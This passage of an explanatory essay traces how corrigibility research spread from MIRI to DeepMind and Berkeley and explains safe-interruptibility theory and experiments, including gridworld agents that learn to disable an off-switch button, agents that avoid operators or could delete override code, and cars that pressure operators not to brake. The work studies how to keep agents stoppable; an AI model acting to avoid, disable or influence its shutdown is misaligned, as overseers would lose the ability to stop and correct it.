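Russell and MIRI's researchers moved in the same circles by early 2015. He signed an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* lists Bostrom, Orseau, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's three founders among the other signatories, and Yudkowsky's co-authors on *Corrigibility* signed too. Muehlhauser (2015), in *February 2015 Newsletter*, told MIRI's supporters that the letter cited several MIRI papers. He added that Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, $10 million to distribute for research of the kind the letter described.

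A year later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gave examples of such research. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, so Russell had a collaborator there before the Berkeley group presented its off-switch work. These links make it likely that Russell knew of MIRI's research, but they don't show that he used it.

### The colloquium and the off-switch talk

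Better evidence comes from the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI), which MIRI and FHI hosted at MIRI's offices in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) said the series would bring together researchers from universities and industry to work on questions in FLI's research priorities, including transparency, error-tolerance and the specification of preferences. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the series included 17 talks and four weekend workshops, and more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. About 15 were present on a typical day, so speakers and listeners had plenty of chances to talk.

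Russell gave the opening talk at MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. The programme lists "Corrigibility" as a topic for the second week, with his name and that of MIRI's Patrick LaVictoire beside it. On 8 June Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, spoke on "The Off-Switch: Designing Corrigible, yet Functional, Artificial Agents". He proposed a cooperative game in which the robot is uncertain about human preferences. On 16 June Armstrong spoke about indifference and other ways to make AI safe without fully solving the problem of its goals.

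The slides of the June talk are the most direct evidence of MIRI's influence on Berkeley. In *The Off Switch*, Hadfield-Menell quotes all four conditions of the informal definition of corrigibility and cites Soares and colleagues for them. He titles several slides "The Shutdown Problem". He then considers the 2015 paper's best attempt at a solution, making the agent indifferent to shutdown, and credits the paper for it. He rejects the proposal because it can't give the agent an incentive to preserve people's ability to shut it down.

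MIRI's influence is harder to see in the published paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their model "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem but omit the 2015 paper's four conditions. They describe that paper as an initial step in formalising Omohundro's arguments, which treats Omohundro as the source and MIRI's paper as an earlier attempt at the same task.

The colloquium can't have started the Berkeley work, since the June slides already contained three theorems, but it may have affected how the group explained its results. The published paper, unlike the slides, compares the robot's reason for deferring to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. MIRI's recap mentions discussions at the colloquium about "corrigibility viewed as a value-of-information problem" but doesn't name the participants. The Berkeley researchers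 could equally have introduced the idea themselves.

### What the funding shows

The talk also took place nearly twelve weeks before the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists topics the center was expected to study, including learning values from text and video, and how human inconsistency affects those values. Shutdown wasn't on the list, so there is no sign that the funder asked for the off-switch paper.

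Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. The off-switch paper acknowledges CHAI, Open Philanthropy, FLI, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and the US National Science Foundation. MIRI is not among these funders. The FLI money connects Berkeley to the wider group behind the open letter, as do Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, two of CHAI's outside collaborators, who both spoke at the colloquium. But these connections are much weaker evidence of influence than the quotations in Hadfield-Menell's slides.

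### The papers and the people

Only a few people worked on shutdown or correction at either place. These were the main papers between 2015 and 2018:

- **June 2016, DeepMind and FHI:** Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, on safely interruptible agents.
- **November 2016, CHAI:** Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, on the off-switch game. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first version to 24 November.
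- **May 2017, CHAI:** Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, on when a robot should obey human orders.
- **November 2017, DeepMind:** Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna, Pedro Ortega, Tom Everitt, Andrew Lefrancq, Orseau and Shane Legg, on the test environments.

Fourteen people wrote these four papers, and nobody wrote for both groups. Armstrong is the only one who had also worked on *Corrigibility*.

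The groups followed each other's work. At one of the joint seminars in 2016, FHI's Owain Evans led a discussion of the Berkeley paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the interruptibility results "complementary to ours". The colloquium may also have contributed to DeepMind's later tests. Its participants, including Armstrong and Everitt, helped develop practice environments for learning agents, and some of these environments illustrated interruptibility.

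### How MIRI, Oxford and the press described the 2016 paper

In its announcement, MIRI called the DeepMind paper "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility" and an attempt to formalise one piece of it. MIRI explained that utility indifference had dealt with a different piece, changes to an agent's goals, whereas Orseau and Armstrong dealt with changes to its policy. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) likewise described the topic as a subproblem of corrigibility, seen from the viewpoint of machine learning, and called the paper "groundbreaking".

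In its announcement, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover training on Earth. Its operators shut it down and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds, but it shouldn't learn to count on this, because nobody will be on Mars to do it. Armstrong said in the announcement that interruptibility and "the related general idea of corrigibility" allow people to change an agent's values without resistance. His claim about interruptibility goes further than the paper, in which an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions but leaves its reward function unchanged.

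All these descriptions came from MIRI or from people who had co-written the 2015 paper, who had reason to see the new work as part of their programme. Orseau didn't use MIRI's vocabulary when he explained the work to Business Insider, but he gave much the same motive, saying that an agent which foresees a shutdown "will try to resist so as to get its reward". The World Economic Forum reprinted his explanation in *What if robots decide they want to take control?*

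The paper received far more press attention than such work usually does. FHI counted more than a hundred media articles, and DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg pinned tweets about it. Most of the headlines came from a phrase in the abstract, where Orseau and Armstrong write that an operator may need to press "the big red button". Newsweek presented the button as Google's answer to the fear that people will be unable to switch off a machine more capable than themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* (2016) referred to a "kill switch" but also quoted Orseau telling the BBC that current knowledge "doesn't require us to be worried".

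El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called "Google's big red button" a misleading description. They wrote that installing a kill switch is no technical challenge, and that the difficulty is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off. They were right, and Soares and colleagues had made much the same point about their own button. *The "big red button" is too late* adds that journalists hailed Orseau and Armstrong's work as a way to "save the world", which the two had never claimed, but that their image of a button naturally suggested a last-minute emergency measure.

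The coverage also obscured the problem's origin. The story that the World Economic Forum reprinted credits DeepMind and Oxford and mentions MIRI only as the website hosting the paper.

### Influence from MIRI or a common source?

Both groups might have reached the problem without MIRI, since Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued that capable agents would resist shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong cite both for this concern, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Omohundro. MIRI's influence is hard to separate completely from Omohundro's and Bostrom's, because Bostrom ran the institute that employed Armstrong.

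A common source explains why DeepMind was concerned about the problem, but not the work it did. *Safely Interruptible Agents* shares an author, Stuart Armstrong, with *Corrigibility*, and cites his earlier attempt to solve the same problem with compensatory rewards. Direct transmission explains the work better, although Armstrong brought ideas that he had begun to develop before MIRI took up the subject.

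At Berkeley, the common source accounts for Russell's concern about AI. He was citing Bostrom and Omohundro in 2014, and his preferred remedy, a machine that learns what people value from what they do, showed no visible influence from MIRI. But GiveWell's notes of the 2014 interview contain nothing about switching machines off. Two years later his group had a definition of corrigibility, a "shutdown problem" and an objection to indifference, and the slides credit the 2015 paper with the definition and the indifference proposal. The Berkeley researchers probably got the specific question from MIRI's work, and they answered it with a method they were already developing for another purpose.

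## Safely interruptible agents: learning that ignores interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong start with two familiar difficulties of reinforcement learning. Reward functions are hard to get right (one agent learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so as not to lose), and a robot that learns by trial and error may break itself or its surroundings. They then turn to "a related but different problem". Assuming the reward function is correct, they ask how to keep the operator's interventions during learning from pushing the agent towards undesirable behaviour.

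People therefore press the button because the agent is still learning and is about to do damage, or because they want to borrow the robot for another job. They no longer use it to correct a mistaken goal.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can either stay in a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it has a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips. It learns to expect less reward from going outside than the designers intended, and it may come to prefer sorting boxes.

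One could object that the robot has learned something true, because trips outside really do bring in fewer boxes if people will always fetch it in from the rain. Orseau and Armstrong hold that the agent treats the interventions as part of the task even though they "should be considered external" to it. Treating them as external is the designer's choice. It is clearly right for the Mars rover training on Earth, but in the warehouse it is right only if the operators want the robot to keep going out despite the rain, or expect to stop rescuing it.

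Deleting every episode in which someone intervened, the obvious repair, can still leave the agent with biased estimates. The forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between action b, worth γ/2, and action a, worth γ/3. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Action a leads either to a good outcome worth 2/3 or to a place where the operators always interrupt the agent, and the average before discounting is 1/3. Once the operators delete the interrupted episodes, only the good outcomes of a remain in the data, so a appears to be worth 2γ/3. That is more than γ/2, so the agent switches to a and reaches the place where it is interrupted more often than before.

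### Interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong keep all the data and change what the agent does. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy that its operators have chosen instead of its own. An initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt now. It might return 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or when a signal arrives from an operator's remote control. The interruption policy π_INT then determines what the agent does, such as stepping back from the cliff or standing still. Finally, a number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often interruptions take effect. If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is

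θ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a)

θ is the probability that a button press works, not the probability that someone presses the button. With θ at 0.9 and I at 1, one press in ten has no effect. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat I and θ as parts of the agent rather than its environment.

The purpose of this arrangement is to change what the learning algorithm records. Suppose a person stops the robot in the rain. If the algorithm treats the stop as an event in the environment, it records that the robot went to get a box and earned nothing, which lowers its estimate for getting boxes. If the operator instead takes over the controls and drives the robot inside, the algorithm records that the robot turned back and earned nothing. That record is accurate and gives no evidence against getting boxes. The algorithm treats turning back as the robot's own decision. Orseau and Armstrong consider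 this a solution to half of the problem.

It also means that some ways of stopping a robot don't count as interruptions in the paper's sense. If a person picks the robot up and carries it inside, the robot itself has taken no action, so the algorithm would still record that standing still in the rain leads to being indoors. To benefit from the method, the warehouse's owners would need a robot that drives itself inside on command.

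### The definition, and an agent that fails it

The algorithm must also learn the right thing from these records. While an agent is learning under repeated interruptions, its policy at any moment can be compared with the best possible policy by the discounted reward each would earn if nobody interrupted the agent again. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between the two shrinks to zero as it goes on learning. In the strong version the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1, and in the weak version its average over time does. This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy. For each combination, the designers may choose how θ changes over time, provided that it approaches 1, so that nearly every press eventually works.

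An agent that already follows the optimal policy trivially meets the definition, by Theorem 7. Designers could therefore train a robot without interruptions, fix its policy and add the button afterwards. But Orseau and Armstrong want the property to hold for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them, because the agents' surroundings keep changing.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses a small example to prove that the definition excludes something. An agent starts in state 1, where action b earns 0.9 and keeps it there, while action a earns 1 and takes it to state 2. Action a also earns 1 in state 2, but this is where the operators interrupt the agent, forcing it to take b, which earns 0 there. The discount factor is 0.5.

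If nobody interrupts, the best policy is always to take a:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

Now let θ be 0.5 or more. The same policy earns 1 at the first step, and at the second it earns 1 at most half the time. Even if nothing goes wrong after that, the total is at most

1 + 0.5 · 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

An agent that always takes b in state 1 gets 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. It never enters state 2, so nobody interrupts it.

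An agent that takes interruptions into account will therefore choose b and stay where nobody can interrupt it, without disabling anything. This is the best it can do while the operators keep interrupting, but it is the behaviour they wanted to avoid. Judged as if the interruptions had stopped, the agent falls 0.2 short of the optimum at every moment and never improves, so by Theorem 8 it fails even the weak version of the definition.

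A safely interruptible agent must therefore pass up reward that it could get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the difference from their own work in similar terms. They look for situations in which the optimal policy itself lets a person turn the agent off, whereas Orseau and Armstrong look for conditions under which turning it off doesn't interfere with learning the optimal policy.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

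Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms for learning without a model. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the discounted reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After every step, both move the estimate for the action just taken a little way towards a target:

target = reward received + γ · (estimated value of what comes next)

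Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in the new state, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next. This makes Sarsa on-policy and Q-learning off-policy, meaning that Q-learning can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one.

The example with two states shows how an interruption can affect the calculation. Suppose both algorithms start with correct estimates for an uninterrupted agent. In state 2, action a is then worth 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1. The agent takes a in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2.

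| Algorithm | Next action used in the target | Target if nobody interrupts | Target if someone interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimate | 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | The one the agent actually takes | 2 | 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5 |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the agent's own policy | 2 | 2 |

(The figures for Sarsa and Safe Sarsa leave out the occasional random action that the agent takes to explore.)

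With interruptions half the time, Sarsa's estimate for entering state 2 drifts towards 1.75. Its estimate for staying in state 1 starts at 0.9 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.9, so the agent soon prefers to stay, and that estimate then settles at 1.8. Q-learning's estimate for entering state 2 remains at 2. The Q-learning agent still learns during interruptions that b earns nothing in state 2, but it never counts the forced b as a consequence of entering that state.

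In general, Sarsa values what comes next at

θ · I · (average estimate under π_INT) + (1 − θ · I) · (highest estimate)

once it has learned for long enough and explores very little. As θ rises, the operators' policy gets more weight in this sum, so a more reliable button gives Sarsa a larger bias.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with one change. When the algorithm computes its target, it draws the next action from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption has made the agent do something else. They call the result Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible in the strong sense, as Q-learning is. Both proofs assume a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, bounded rewards, and suitably shrinking step sizes. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy explores less and less.

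*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the Q-learning result at DeepMind. It covers any situation in which the action carried out may differ from the one the policy selected, whether because of interruptions, constraints, worn-out motors or an overseer who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent proceed. As long as the agent still tries everything often enough, Q-learning ignores all such modifications and learns the policy that would be best without them.

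Langlois and Everitt also correct the usual explanation, Orseau and Armstrong's dichotomy between off-policy and on-policy algorithms. They class Safe Sarsa, which they call "virtual" Sarsa, as on-policy because it still learns from actions drawn from the agent's current policy, yet it ends up with the same result as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Safe Sarsa could be called off-policy in a stricter sense, because an interrupted agent isn't following the policy whose value it learns. But the label matters less than whether the learning target uses the agent's own next action or the one imposed by the interruption.

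Langlois and Everitt's analysis also bears on a question that Orseau and Armstrong left open, whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong had mentioned policy search, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. Langlois and Everitt show that black-box methods of this kind favour whichever policy is best with the interruptions included, which in the two-state example means staying in state 1. These methods can also favour policies that only look acceptable to an overseer. Ordinary Sarsa, by contrast, accounts for future modifications but ignores any that apply to its present action, so it may avoid places where people interrupt but has no incentive to disguise what it is doing now.

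A robot that damages its own motors will also carry out actions other than those it selected, and Q-learning ignores this for the same reason that it ignores the operators' interruptions. Langlois and Everitt found that the algorithms that left the off switch alone in one test environment were the ones that failed to avoid impairing themselves in another. A designer can sometimes get an algorithm to ignore interruptions and still avoid damage. For changes that the agent should learn from, the algorithm records the action that the agent selected instead of the one it carried out. Q-learning then treats the damage as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. But the designer has to know in advance which changes these are, and the method fails when a modification depends on more than the agent's current state and chosen action.

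### Why some presses have to fail

Q-learning behaved well in the two-state example only because its estimate for action a in state 2 was correct. If all estimates start at zero and the button always works, Q-learning develops the same bias as Sarsa. The agent never gets to take a in state 2, so its estimate for a stays at zero, and it comes to value b at no more than 0.9. Entering state 2 therefore looks worth at most 1 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 1.45, so the agent stays in state 1, where staying is worth 1.8.

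For this reason, θ has to stay below 1 and approach it slowly. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that are slow enough. In the first, the agent explores by choosing a random action with probability c/√n, and θ is 1 − c′/√n. Here n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state, and c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1.

Consider a state with four actions, where I is always 1 and the interruption policy never takes one particular action that the agent doesn't currently prefer. To try that action, the agent needs the interruption to fail and must also happen to pick the action while exploring. The probability of both is

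(c′/√n) · (c/4√n) = c · c′ / 4n

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will try the action infinitely often. If the chance of a failed interruption shrank like 1/n instead, with the same rate of exploration, the probabilities of trying the action would have a finite sum. The agent would then almost certainly stop trying the action eventually, perhaps before learning its value.

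This is enough for a proof, but it can be extremely slow. If c and c′ are both 1, the expected number of tries reaches one after 31 visits. But θ is then 0 on the first visit, so the interruption can't work, and it still fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit. Lowering c′ to 0.1 makes interruptions work at least nine times in ten from the start, but the expected number of tries then reaches one only after about 10¹⁷ visits. States in which people rarely interrupt don't have this problem. Where they interrupt every time, a designer who follows this schedule has to accept either interruptions that often fail or an agent that may never learn what it missed by being interrupted.

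The second schedule sets θ to 1 − c′/log t, where t is the total number of steps. With c′ = 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster while keeping some guarantee.

The requirement to try everything also fits badly with some of the proposed uses. "Safely Interruptible Agents" suggests that operators could take control of a robot whose misbehaviour "may lead to irreversible consequences". But the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, which for a robot at the top of a cliff includes stepping off. They also require that the agent can get back to the top afterwards, so neither theorem applies where a mistake is permanent.

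### An ideal agent that doesn't resist

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that Q-learning and Sarsa need strong assumptions about the environment, and ask whether safe interruptibility is possible in a much wider range of environments. The best-known model of a universal learner is AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a prior probability, updates these probabilities based on what it observes, and plans accordingly. No computer could run it. It is also a poor candidate here because its prior can lead it to settle on a bad policy and never explore enough to find out, so it doesn't always approach optimal behaviour even when nobody interrupts it.

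"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses an agent that Hutter and Tor Lattimore defined in 2011, which learns to act optimally, in the weak sense, in every computable environment without randomness. At each point, the agent goes through a numbered list of all such environments, picks the first one consistent with everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for it. Now and then it explores by acting at random, for longer periods as time passes.

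Orseau and Armstrong make two small changes to the original agent. That agent starts exploring with probability 1/t at time t, so θ could rise no faster than 1 − 1/log(log t), and 38% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. They raise the probability to about 1/√t, which lets θ rise as 1 − 1/log t. They also prevent the agent from changing its policy in the middle of a stretch without exploration, which simplifies the proof. They prove in Theorem 18 that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

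The proof first shows that the agent eventually settles on one environment for good. The agent only moves down its list, and it can never move past the true environment because no observation will contradict that one. The proof then shows that exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so the agent mostly follows the best policy for the environment it has settled on.

The last step is to show that this policy is good enough in the true environment. Suppose it kept losing a significant amount of reward. Then some fixed-length sequence of actions would expose the difference between the two environments. The agent performs that sequence only if it starts exploring, goes uninterrupted throughout and picks the right actions by chance. This is very unlikely at any given time, but the probability shrinks slowly enough that it happens infinitely often. The agent would therefore have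 discovered its error and moved on, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

### Does this refute the argument for resistance?

Orseau and Armstrong offer the theorem as a counterexample to Omohundro's and Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. They write that their agent "will not try to prevent" an operator from repeatedly forcing it to follow a suboptimal policy.

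The theorem refutes the claim that any agent intelligent enough to master every environment must resist. But the way this agent plans keeps it from resisting. Each environment it considers is a rule for what it will observe after each action. None includes the possibility that something will replace its next action, because the override is part of the agent. It therefore plans as though it will carry out every step itself, however many times it has failed to do so. It resembles a chess program more than the planners Omohundro had in mind, which understand how people can stop them. The theorem gives one way to counteract the drive he described, but it works only if the override is kept out of the agent's model.

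Yudkowsky pressed this point in 2017. His main objection is that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an AI that foresees being switched off before anyone has ever switched it off. He describes the method as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. That is closer to Armstrong's earlier compensatory rewards than to the 2016 paper, in which Q-learning uses the real reward and the action the agent actually took, but his objection doesn't depend on this description.

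The ideal agent is a partial answer, because it plans ahead and still doesn't resist interruption. But it doesn't foresee interruptions. A planner that foresaw them and maximised the reward it would actually receive would choose 1.8 over 1.75 in the two-state example and stay away from its operators.

Yudkowsky also objects that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. The same example supports him, because an agent that could delete the override could then take action a forever and earn 2, more than it would get by complying or hiding. Orseau and Armstrong's mathematics can't represent this option, because actions affect only the environment, which doesn't include the override. Yudkowsky says the idea is hard even to phrase within reinforcement learning.

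A real button, unlike θ, is an object in the world. Safe interruptibility removes one reason for the agent to disable the button but doesn't give it a reason to leave the button alone. If the kitchen robot's shortest route to the coffee knocks the button off the wall, a safely interruptible robot will take that route, because it would do so if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. The robot still meets the definition, because the definition covers every initiation function, including one that can't be triggered once the button is broken. Utility indifference doesn't protect its button either.

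*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility more strictly. Operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with and that developers build outside its reasoning loop. Engineers are now expected to provide what Orseau and Armstrong assumed. In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) identified a further assumption, that the agent perceives its environment perfectly. They showed that when an adversary can interfere, designers must trade the probability that the agent ends up following the optimal policy against the probability that it escapes from a danger the adversary has created.

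Failed presses create another difficulty, similar to the one that defeated the causal repair of utility indifference. An operator whose press does nothing is likely to try something else, such as pulling the plug, which is an event in the environment and costs the agent reward. The agent learns what its own choices are worth when no interruption takes effect, so it learns from these cases. It could therefore acquire a reason to keep people from wanting to stop it, even though it has no reason to avoid the interruption itself. The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare the agent with the policy that is optimal without interruptions, and that policy might include managing the operators.

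The guarantee also doesn't cover how long learning takes or what happens in the meantime. For the ideal agent, the comparison with the optimal policy always starts from the agent's current situation, including any damage it has already done. An agent that wrecks the warehouse in its first week and then acts as well as it can from there counts as optimal in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong adopt this standard because no agent can avoid every permanent mistake in an environment it doesn't yet know. The standard is reasonable for a theory of learning, but someone who wants an emergency button cares mostly about the early period, when the agent is still learning.

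Their published replies to such worries are modest. Orseau said that "no system is ever going to be foolproof" and that the aim is to make it as good as possible, according to The Week's *This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion*. He told the BBC that work on AI safety should start before any problem arises, a remark The Christian Science Monitor repeated. In the paper, he and Armstrong limit the aim to interruptions in the ways the designers have specified, not by anyone at any time.

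Orseau and Armstrong also concede that their approach may not work for scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at two o'clock every night. Before a planned pause, operators want the agent to finish or secure whatever it is doing, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again won't prepare for one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) attributes the difficulty instead to θ, since an interruption that takes effect only with some probability can't keep to a timetable. The agent would still fail to prepare, however, even if every interruption took effect. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions "may require a completely different solution". The agent would have to plan for the coming interruption without having a reason to avoid it.

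## Tests and extensions of safe interruptibility

The 2016 theorems apply to algorithms that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. In November 2017 DeepMind tested whether the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning also held for agents built on neural networks. The tests appeared in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues), which introduced small environments covering eight safety problems. Each environment is a board of at most ten by ten squares, on which the agent moves one square at a time. Leike, Martic and colleagues offered the environments as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves on such a board is unlikely to behave safely anywhere more complicated.

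### The off-switch environment

The interruption test takes place in a warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route runs through a narrow corridor, where one square has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent. An interrupted agent has to stay on that square, still losing 1 point per step, until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the board disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour.

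The agent sees its reward. It never sees a second score, the performance function, which measures what the designers wanted. In this environment the performance function equals the reward in episodes without an interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the lengths of the two routes as 8 and 12 steps, and the other figures follow from the rules:

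| Route | Reward without interruption | Reward with interruption | Average reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 42 | −100 | −29 | 42 |
| By way of the button | 38 | Cannot happen | 38 | 38 |

An agent that maximises its average reward therefore presses the button, which costs it 4 points of performance.

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learns on-policy, adjusting its policy according to how well its own recent actions turned out. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, learns off-policy in the version they used. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C sometimes collapsed during training. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions and walked straight through, as the theory predicted.

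Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code. When the environment interrupts an agent that has chosen to go left, it replaces the choice with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. The researchers had to make Rainbow record "up" instead of "left". Otherwise, even though Rainbow learns off-policy, it would have learned that going left in the corridor often fails, and the detour could have looked worthwhile. The change met Orseau and Armstrong's condition that an interruption must count as the agent's own action.

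The same indifference did harm in another environment, where the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points on its way to a gold coin worth 50. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it learned what the best policy would earn if it could always follow that policy. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the flask.

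Leike and colleagues define the problem as designing agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". This is closer to the second and third requirements of the 2015 paper than to the 2016 definition, which concerns what the agent learns in the long run. But their performance function measures only whether the agent took a detour to the button that disables the off switch. If the button lay on the direct route, an agent could step on it and still score 42. They call the function an imperfect approximation and warn against training an agent on it because that could introduce a bias.

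Orseau and Armstrong had assumed a correct reward function, but Leike and colleagues list interruptibility among the specification problems, in which the reward leaves out something the designers care about. One remedy they suggest is to teach the agent, through human feedback, that disabling any interruption mechanism is bad. An agent that had learned this would have a reason to leave the button alone, which Rainbow doesn't have.

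### Several learners, and what to do with interrupted experience

These results concern a single agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the guarantee can fail when several agents learn side by side, even if each uses a safely interruptible algorithm. In their example, two self-driving cars share a narrow road, and each earns reward for speed and loses some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't brake when Bob's car is close, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, since the penalty is small and neither car has to slow down any more. As a result, Adam is afraid to brake even when it snows and he wants to slow down.

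Adam's brake still works, but the cars' behavior has made him unwilling to use it. The 2015 paper's second requirement was meant to exclude this kind of influence over operators. An algorithm that ignores its own interruptions doesn't help, because nobody ever interrupts Bob's car. Adam's braking is part of the environment that Bob's car learns from.

The 2016 definition is also hard to apply to such a system. It compares the agent with the best possible policy, but the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and the other is still learning. The two may never settle down at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of single learning steps, with two conditions:

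- There is a schedule on which interruptions become fully reliable while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probabilities for an agent's next estimate don't depend on how often interruptions take effect.

This guarantee is weaker than the 2016 one because it doesn't imply that any agent learns a good policy. Interruptions can also make the agents visit some situations more often than others, which may push them towards one stable pattern of behaviour when several are possible.

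Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent can see what all the others do, because a set of actions has the same outcome whether the agents chose them or an operator imposed them. It fails if each agent sees only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which agents a and b each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if they match. The operators try to force agent a to play 0 and agent b to play 1. Suppose agent b currently prefers 0 but picks at random one time in five. Without interruptions, it plays 0 in 90% of rounds, so agent a earns an average of 0.9 by playing 0. If interruptions take effect nine times in ten, agent b plays 0 in only 0.1 · 0.9 = 9% of rounds, and agent a earns an average of 0.09 from the same choice. Agent a can't tell that an operator is responsible, so it learns a low value for 0.

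They solve this by sending every agent a signal after each step that indicates whether any agent was interrupted, and by deleting the interrupted steps before the agents learn from them. In the example, agent a then learns only from rounds in which agent b chose freely, and a's estimate returns to 0.9.

El Mhamdi and colleagues delete only the steps on which an interruption takes effect. The similar repair that left single agents with biased estimates deleted whole episodes, including the step that led the agent to the place where people interrupt it. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the chosen action but not on what happens next, and they prove that the remaining steps then give an accurate picture of the environment. The proof would not apply if operators interrupted in response to the outcome of a step.

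The method needs a signal that reaches every agent, and it gets slower as the number of agents grows. The proof has to cover the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step and the agents can learn only when they all escape interruption at the same moment. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice. They left neural networks for later work and warned that a network might overfit the situations that interruptions push the agents into.

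*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) replaces the interrupted experience instead of deleting it. A button switches the agent's sensors and motors from the real robot to a simulation, where the agent keeps working and earning reward while a person steers the robot out of danger. A copy of the agent that cannot learn then drives the robot back to work before the learning agent returns from the simulation. Riedl and Harrison tested this on a small grid with a simulated person who pressed the button 50 times per trial. An ordinary Q-learning agent interrupted during training learned to disable the button and earned 9,945 points per trial. With the simulation, the agent left the button alone and earned 9,967, the same as an agent that was never interrupted. The gradual return matters. When they removed it, moved the button and dropped the penalty for idle steps, the agent disabled the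 button every time. The method depends on giving the agent a false belief, which Armstrong had considered dangerous in a very capable system, and Riedl and Harrison say it offers no guarantee if the agent can inspect or modify its own code.

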